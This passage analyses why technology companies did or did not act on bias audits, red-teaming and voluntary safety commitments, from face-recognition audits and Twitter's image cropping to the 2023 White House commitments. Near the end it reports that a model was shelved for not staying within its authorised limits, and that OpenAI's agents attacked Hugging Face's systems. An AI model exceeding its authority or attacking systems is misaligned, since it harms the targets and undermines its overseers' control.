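effect of the audit = change in the named companies − change in the unnamed companies

The named companies' error rates fell by an average of 22.5 points. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their change over the same period is unknown. If their products had been just as inaccurate in 2017 as in 2018, the audit could account for the whole 22.5 points. But if Amazon's error rate had been 50 per cent in 2017 and Kairos's 45 per cent, they would have improved by an average of about 20.5 points without being named, and the audit could account for only about two points.

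The companies were not assigned to the two groups at random either. Buolamwini and Gebru picked large companies with public products. Raji and Buolamwini later added Amazon because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos is therefore a poor example of a company that the audit did not influence. In August 2018 its error rate was only 5.5 percentage points higher than IBM's.

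Other evidence makes it likely that the audit had an effect. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and the products improved most for the group the audit had singled out, though they also had the most room to improve there. Microsoft's product had failed on one darker-skinned woman in five, and the company nearly eliminated the fault within about six months of receiving the paper. It could presumably have done so earlier if someone with enough authority had made it a priority.

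The link is weakest for Megvii, which improved the most but said little in public about the audit, at least in English.

Fixing this fault was also in the companies' commercial interest, because it gave them more accurate products to sell. The products' overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. An audit that recommended giving up a profitable product would have been a harder test of outside pressure.

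### Had the companies only learned to pass this test?

The researchers had not given the companies the photographs before the re-test, but the paper described the collection in enough detail for IBM to build a similar one, which it did. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version, about a fifth of the rate the researchers found in the re-test.

The results differed largely because IBM counted only answers in which its software had at least 99 per cent confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. Suppose a product classifies 100 faces, 60 of them with at least 99 per cent confidence, and gets two of those 60 and 15 of the other 40 wrong. Its error rate is 3.3 per cent by IBM's method and 17 per cent by the auditors'. IBM's method is reasonable for a customer who discards uncertain answers, but misleading for one who uses them all.

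A company can also improve its gender classification without improving its other face products. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including some that check whether two photographs show the same person. These wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. A false match can lead police to the wrong person, which is more serious than a wrong gender label.

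To fix the bias, IBM assembled a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures, but the people in them had not agreed to help train face recognition. Because the audit had measured only accuracy, IBM could improve its score while treating people worse in other ways.

### Amazon disputes the findings

Amazon's product made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but made mistakes on 31.4% of darker-skinned women. Amazon disputed the findings, as Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reported in January 2019.

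In Amazon's defence, the audit tested whether software could tell men from women, while police wanted to match a face to a name. A product that was bad at classifying gender might still be good at matching faces. But the government's tests that year found racial gaps in matching too, so Amazon's customers had good reason to ask for evidence that its product was an exception.

In June 2019 Buolamwini told a committee of the US Congress that she had met "corporate hostility" for publishing research on bias in an existing product. This is her side of the dispute, but uninvited auditors do have to defend their work in public against companies with far more money and staff, a problem that invited testers mostly avoid.

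### The decisions of June 2020

In June 2020, during widespread protests against racism in the United States, three companies restricted face recognition. IBM left the market and shut down its service. Amazon said it would stop police from using its product for at least a year. Microsoft repeated that it would not let police use its technology until there was a federal law on the subject.

The protests explain the timing much better than the audits do. Gender Shades had been public for 28 months and the findings on Amazon for 17, and Amazon had spent part of that time disputing them. Inaccuracy cannot have been the only reason, since Microsoft had almost closed the gap that Gender Shades measured. By 2020 people were also arguing about whether police should have facial recognition at all, and a more accurate product might make surveillance worse.

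But the protesters were angry about policing in general, and the audits had helped to connect that anger to face recognition. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to police. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies, and San Francisco and other cities were already restricting or banning face recognition. The audits were probably one reason the companies chose to give up this product, although without the protests they might have kept selling it to police.

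IBM gave up a whole line of business, while Amazon paused one use of its product and kept its other customers. Google had decided in 2018, before any of these audits named it, to hold off on selling a general-purpose product, so internal review could sometimes lead a company to hold back before an outside audit did.

### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter's case began with complaints from ordinary users. From 2018 the company used a model to crop large photographs for people's timelines. The model had learned from records of where people look in pictures. It scored each part of a photograph, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point.

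In September 2020 users posted tall pictures with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and Twitter's preview often showed the white one. The best-known example paired the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama. One user ran a more systematic test of 92 pairs. NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020) reports that Twitter at first replied that its testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, but promised more analysis.

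Twitter described that earlier test in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). Before launching the model, staff had paired faces from different groups, such as white and Black or male and female, and recorded which face scored higher. They did this 200 times for each combination. Twitter admitted that it should have published the method at the time.

Staff then tested the model on more pictures. A fair model would choose each group in half of the pairs. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported these departures from 50 per cent:

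- 8 points in favour of women over men;
- 4 points in favour of white people over Black people;
- 7 points in favour of white women over Black women;
- 2 points in favour of white men over Black men.

The first test was too small to detect some of these differences reliably. A model that chooses the white face 54 per cent of the time will choose it in about 108 of 200 pairs. Chance alone often produces that result, and a statistician would usually want about 114 before calling it bias. With such a model, a test of 200 pairs would reach that number only about one time in five. Twitter's first answer to its users, that it had found no bias, was therefore honest but weak, because the result partly reflected how few pairs the company had tested.

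In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) explained how the software could amplify a small bias. If one face scores 0.90 for interest and another scores 0.91, the software will choose the second every time, even though the scores are almost equal. The three Twitter employees recommended removing this kind of cropping, arguing that even a model with perfectly equal scores would take the choice of crop away from the person who posted the picture.

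Twitter mostly followed this advice. In March 2021 it began testing a display on phones that showed photographs of standard proportions in full, and by May it had released it to everyone. It was still working on other formats.

The dates suggest that users' complaints, rather than the new test, prompted the change. On 1 October 2020, Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping, though it still said publicly that its analyses had shown no bias. The later test gave it better reasons for a decision it had already begun to make. Twitter also gave up fairly little, just a consistent photo size and a somewhat more compact timeline.

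Users had complained that Twitter's software sometimes cropped pictures of women to their bodies. Twitter had checked 100 pictures each of men and women and found no significant problem. But in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane chose 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events and found that Twitter's model cropped 138 of them (41 per cent) in this way. The model often focused on a sponsor's logo behind the woman, and the crop happened to include her body and leave out her face.

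They also tested Google's and Apple's cropping software, which almost never made this mistake but showed racial and gender biases of its own. In 500 pairings of a white woman with a Black woman, Twitter's model chose the white woman 409 times, while Apple's chose the Black woman 396 times.

These figures need some caution. Prabhu and colleagues warned that small changes to a picture's lighting, background or shape could completely change the results, so a company could easily design a test that made its software look fair, and an outsider could design one that made it look terrible. Their audit is useful partly because they published their code and data, as Twitter had published its code, so others can check which choices produced the numbers.

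### From complaints to an invitation

In the summer of 2021 Twitter opened the cropping algorithm to the public and made it the subject of its bias bounty, paying outsiders to continue the testing they had begun uninvited. Twitter had already removed the crop from most photographs on phones, so the bounty's findings could do little to change that decision. They could still help Twitter, and others with similar software, avoid the same faults elsewhere.

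According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock called the opening of the algorithm a step forward but said companies also needed internal "bias and harms teams". Twitter had such a team, called Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, which included two of the three employees who analysed the cropping.

Public pressure had led Twitter to investigate its algorithm and publish what it found, but in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, it laid off most of the team that had done this work.

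## Why did test findings change some decisions and not others?

Five things could explain why a company acted on one finding and ignored another: whether the testers could block a launch, how early they tested, how much it would cost to act, what competitors were doing, and how much the company controlled access to its product and publication of the results. None of these explains every case, but cost seems to explain the most. Companies often made cheap repairs no matter who had found the fault. It helped to have someone inside the company who could block a launch when the repair was expensive.

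Companies rarely publish the arguments behind such decisions, but researchers have interviewed staff who took part in them. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) is based on interviews with 17 people at well-known technology companies, most of whom handled ethics as part of their jobs, and on meetings of such staff that the researchers attended. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 26 people from 19 organisations. More than half worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did so as volunteers outside their official jobs. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, four of whom worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics, and on about 40 hours the researchers spent at talks, conferences and online seminars.

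The interviewees and their employers are anonymous, so nobody can match their accounts to particular launches at Google, Meta or OpenAI. The interviewees may also be unrepresentative, because Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Still, three separate research teams heard much the same complaints.

### Authority over the launch

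Google refused a credit-scoring deal in 2020 because the committee that considered such deals voted unanimously against it and had the authority to turn it down. Bard's reviewers could only advise, and Google launched the chatbot against their advice.

Like Bard's reviewers, many of the staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed could recommend a change but not require it. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president was "willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a product launch. Another man, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected that he would have to tell teams to cancel a launch without the seniority to make that decision or any protection if he spoke up.

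Rakova and colleagues presented their early results at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed how an AI company should organise this work. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto a system regardless of other considerations.

A veto has practical problems too. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that small teams could not keep auditing every product. He had an interest in saying so, since academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias. But he was probably right about the workload. If a team of about 30 people, like Google's, had a veto over everything, it would either hold up hundreds of projects or approve most without looking closely.

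Testers without authority can also change decisions. DALL·E 2's external testers had no vote on its launch, but OpenAI fixed the gap they found and followed their advice about the first users.

### How early the testers arrived

A company that learns of a problem early has spent less money and has no customers to disappoint. Google's decisions on emotion recognition fit this explanation well. The company refused to add new emotions to a tool but kept the ones its customers already used.

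Staff told Ali and colleagues that ethics reviews went well when a product was still an idea, because their suggestions could still shape it. But teams often came to them after training a model, shortly before launch. One interviewee thought earlier contact would prevent most of the resulting anger, and asked why the team had gone to ethics review "so late in the game".

Early reviews may lead to more changes partly because of which teams ask for them. Where review is voluntary, a team that is willing to change its plans has more reason to ask for review early than a team that only wants approval. Requiring every team to come early might therefore help less than the successful cases suggest.

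It is also easier to postpone acting on an early warning. Facebook's staff found the weakness in its nudity filter before Instagram users were known to exploit it, but the company repaired it only afterwards. Metcalf and colleagues illustrate a similar danger with an example from NASA, the US space agency. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and found that engineers and managers had followed their procedures and had gradually come to treat signs of danger as normal. Metcalf and colleagues add that NASA at least had a clear list of intolerable risks, such as loss of life, while technology companies had no such formal limit.

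### The cost of acting

Twitter paid only a small price when it stopped cropping most photographs on phones automatically, and it acted within months of the complaints.

Most findings have a higher price, and the people who raise them have to justify it. A doctoral student told Ali and colleagues about an internship at a large company that made its money from users' attention. His team wanted to slow down some activity on the platform, and it had to show that the company would otherwise lose more money than the slowdown would cost. In simple form, the team had to show that

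p × L > C

where C is the cost of acting, L is the loss if the harm happens and people blame the company, and p is the probability of that. Suppose a delay costs $2 million and a scandal would cost $50 million. The delay pays for itself if the probability of a scandal is above 4 per cent. The company can estimate C fairly well, because it measures revenue and users' activity every day. It has almost no data for p. The student said he had not seen any evidence that was concrete enough during his time there, so the default was to carry on.

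Managers may never write such a calculation down, but it helps explain how the other conditions work. Early testing makes C smaller, while a competitor's launch makes it larger because each week of delay may lose customers. Journalists and outside auditors raise p. Authority matters because a committee that can refuse a product doesn't have to convince anyone else that the inequality holds.

Product teams can also be wrong about the drawbacks of a change. They often assumed that making their model fairer would make it less accurate, but an interviewee who worked in trust and safety had not found this in practice. Another interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with engineers and offered to help them make a better product. This approach probably made engineers more willing to listen, but it would be of little use to someone who thought the company shouldn't build the product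 at all.

Google's credit-scoring decision is hard to explain by cost, since Google turned away paying customers. The refusal may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks, because a discrimination lawsuit might have been expensive too. But the committee did not first have to show that refusing made commercial sense, and that authority probably made the difference. OpenAI's repair of the DALL·E 2 filter needed no such authority because it fixed an embarrassing fault and let the launch go ahead.

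### Pressure from rivals

Google held back LaMDA and Imagen in 2022, then launched Bard in March 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. Years earlier, an executive had described the same competitive pressure to Metcalf and colleagues, saying that a company following ethical rules that "kind of don't even exist" would be at a disadvantage.

Metcalf and colleagues also noticed that companies copy one another's responses to public scandals but seldom talk about products they decided not to launch. They call the result "blinkered isomorphism", meaning that companies grow alike and share the same blind spots. A manager deciding whether to refuse a product may therefore not know that a competitor has already refused a similar one. Google, for example, did not publicise its credit-scoring refusals at first.

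However, competition does not always determine the outcome. In December 2018 Google held off on selling a general face recognition service, although other companies already sold such services. Less may have been at stake than when ChatGPT appeared. Google lost some cloud customers by waiting, whereas its leaders considered ChatGPT a serious enough threat to declare a "code red".

### Control over access and publication

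If a company decides who may test its product and what they may publish, it can ignore a finding without anyone knowing. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had no such control over the audit of their face analysis products, and *Actionable Auditing* found that all three had at least halved their error rates for darker-skinned women. Metcalf and colleagues cite the original audit, *Gender Shades*, to support the broad claim that companies don't address the biases their own researchers find until somebody challenges the product in public.

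Interviews by Rakova and colleagues support a weaker version of this claim. Interviewees most often described organisations that acted only in response to outside pressure, especially very bad press. But some staff had learned to use the threat of publicity before anything became public. In meetings they asked questions such as "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" (ProPublica is an American investigative news organisation). Uninvited audits and journalism may therefore have helped internal testers even at companies that no journalist was investigating.

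Google decided not to release Imagen, even though it controlled who could use the model and what the public learned about its tests. That decision contradicts the broad claim of Metcalf and colleagues. But a public release would have ended Google's control, because anyone could then have typed in the name of a profession and posted the stereotyped pictures. A company may act on a private finding because it expects outsiders to discover the same thing soon.

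Companies chose to disclose most of the cases that outsiders know about, and there are too few to separate the effects of five causes that often occurred together. None of the cases has a proper comparison group, but there is one in a much older industry.

### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

In 1989 the main American association of chemical manufacturers founded Responsible Care, a programme of safety and pollution rules. The industry had a poor reputation. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the decade.

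Every member of the association had to join Responsible Care, which had ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices but set no targets for pollution. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association with its chief executive's signature. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so over Responsible Care.

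*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked. US law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belonged to the association. King and Lenox used reports from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996 to compare members with non-members, and the years before the programme with the years after.

A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so they weighted each release by its toxicity:

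total emissions = sum of (toxicity weight × pounds released)

Each chemical's weight was 1 divided by the number of pounds at which the government requires a company to report an accidental spill. The weight is 1 for a chemical with a one-pound limit and 1/5,000 for isopropyl alcohol, which has a 5,000-pound limit. A factory that releases 100 pounds of the first chemical and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol therefore scores 100 + 1 = 101. King and Lenox then compared each factory with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

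Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members, and they tended to pollute more for their size and branch of the industry when the programme began. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Its rate of improvement rose after 1990, mostly because of companies outside the programme, while members improved no faster than before.

King and Lenox had expected that companies might join partly for protection. If every member displays the same commitment, the public can't easily tell a careful company from a careless one, and the careless one has less reason to improve. They also suggest that critics may have turned their attention to the companies that had not joined.

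It is not certain that members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox ran a second analysis that compared each company with itself over time, to remove fixed differences between companies, such as a habit of reporting releases more carefully. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the effect was no longer statistically significant. This analysis had little data, because it relied on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Neither analysis found any sign that membership helped.

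King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which was run by American nuclear companies. An earlier study had judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, they competed less, and the institute had the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know what each company is doing and are independent of it.

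A supporter of Responsible Care later defended it in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), pointing out that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party checks. These changes came after the period King and Lenox studied, so they do not contradict the result, but they suggest that the industry had accepted part of the criticism.

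AI companies before 2023 were more like the chemical manufacturers than the nuclear operators. They competed hard, set their own targets and faced no regulator that could stop a release. King and Lenox could study the chemical manufacturers only because the law made every factory report the same measurements, and they warned that such research would be almost impossible in many other industries. A similar study of AI companies could not be done, because no law made them publish comparable figures on the harm their models caused.

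### Ethics washing, or practice for later rules?

Some critics call the companies' measures "ethics washing". Ali and colleagues quote a definition of the term: fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in fair AI systems. Some people inside the industry share this suspicion. An engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

Feffer and Sinha examined six red-teaming exercises from between 2021 and 2023, on systems including GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. All six found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Their suggested explanation, which fits the evidence on authority, is that a company's own staff may never recommend something as drastic as blocking a release, while outsiders who might do so usually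 have no power to enforce it.

They also found that companies published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases. When companies did not explain their repairs, readers could not tell whether the repairs had worked. Some testers also had little time. Those hired online or recruited at a public event spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to repeat whatever kind of attack worked quickly.

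Six cases are a small sample, and Feffer and Sinha found them by searching public reports and news stories. A company that abandons a model after testing may never announce that the model existed, so this method will find few of the launches that testing stopped. The cases show that companies often release a model with some repairs after red teaming, but they don't rule out that red teaming sometimes stops a release.

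The charge of ethics washing also implies that a company would give up little if the public would not find out. Google's unpublicised refusals of credit-scoring work are evidence against that in Google's case. Ali and colleagues think the charge is too simple and prefer the term "decoupling", which means that a company's policies, daily practice and results diverge. A company may publish a policy that nobody follows, or staff may follow it without much effect on the products. Either can happen without an intention to deceive. Many of their interviewees found product teams friendly and got changes made, but success depended on personal contacts and on who happened to care.

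Those contacts were easily lost because companies reorganised so often. The student intern had three different bosses in three months. When a team breaks up, its members lose the colleagues who trusted them and the knowledge of what others had already tried. Google and Meta both moved or split their review teams, and the interviews suggest that the teams probably lost some of their influence.

Defenders of voluntary measures argue that companies can learn faster than legislators. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, accept that such measures let companies try several approaches and use the same one in countries with different laws. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* gives the defenders some support, because Microsoft's testers describe methods for attacking a complete product, rather than only the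 model inside it, that a legislator could hardly have specified in advance.

Another argument is that voluntary practice supplies the content of later rules. In 2022, according to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI knew about red teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times and required federal agencies to write guidelines for it. The government could act so quickly because companies had already tried the method.

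Feffer and Sinha objected that the order's definition left out who should do the testing, which risks testers should look for and what should happen to the findings. The companies' own practices varied most on these points, so the government had turned a vague practice into a rule without making it more precise. A later administration withdrew the order.

Self-regulation can also delay a law. Metcalf and colleagues often heard people at industry events describe it as a way to stave off government regulation. But earlier research on corporate privacy, which Rakova and colleagues discuss, suggests that broadly worded privacy laws gave companies' own specialists more influence, because managers needed their judgement to work out what the law required. Companies used this expertise voluntarily, but a law backed it, much as a regulator backed the nuclear institute.

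### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight written commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models with internal and outside red teams, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting what their models could and could not do. They were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. There were no penalties for breaking them, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

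Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the whole group settled the rest.

The 16 companies scored 53.3 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent. Google scored 76.7 per cent and Meta 66.7 per cent. Results for individual promises varied even more.

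| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report what people should not use it for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-team all the kinds of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
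| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also helps to sell the model. Far fewer showed that they had taken steps that cost more or reduced their control. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams. OpenAI did not, so its high overall score is not evidence that its testers could stop a launch.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. They also report that eleven companies scored zero and none scored more than 66.7 per cent. Even if the other five had all reached that score, the average would be only 20.8 per cent, so 17 per cent is probably the correct figure.

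These scores measure published evidence, so they are an imperfect guide to whether a company kept its promises. A company that protected its models well but kept the details secret, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero. Some companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

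It is also unclear how much the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI had already invited outsiders to test GPT-4 before it signed, so it would have earned some of its points anyway. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices fitted the promises better from the start. To measure the effect, researchers would have needed to score the companies before they signed and, preferably, similar companies that never signed.

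For future commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended precise wording, promises suited to each company's business, and a public report after six months on what each signatory had done. The report would take little effort to produce and would show which companies had not acted on their commitments.

### Promises and a withheld model in 2026

Anthropic had made a stronger promise than any in the White House commitments. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more powerful models, the company pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in a new version in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

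A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful company might take the lead and leave the public no safer. But the new wording allows Anthropic to continue when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic had written the pledge itself, so it didn't need anyone's permission to withdraw it.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor improves on the 2023 commitments and resembles the informed outsider that King and Lenox had in mind. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor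 who finds a serious fault may have to rely on the company's goodwill or on publicity to get it fixed.

The day before the signing, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This decision fits badly with the more pessimistic explanations. OpenAI controlled both the model and the test results, had strong competitors, and had no law forcing it to wait, so based on Bard, one would have expected it to launch the model with a warning label.

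OpenAI's situation was different from the one Google faced in early 2023, though. It had begun to release GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it already had a new model to sell while it held back the next one. A real attack had also made it much harder to dismiss a test result about a model exceeding its authority. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, as Fortune described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

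The internal tests therefore probably mattered, but the earlier attack may have determined how seriously OpenAI's leaders took them. It is too early to know whether OpenAI has stopped the launch or only delayed it. If the company releases the model later, it could publish results from the same tests for the old and new versions. Outsiders could then see whether OpenAI had repaired the fault or accepted a lower standard.
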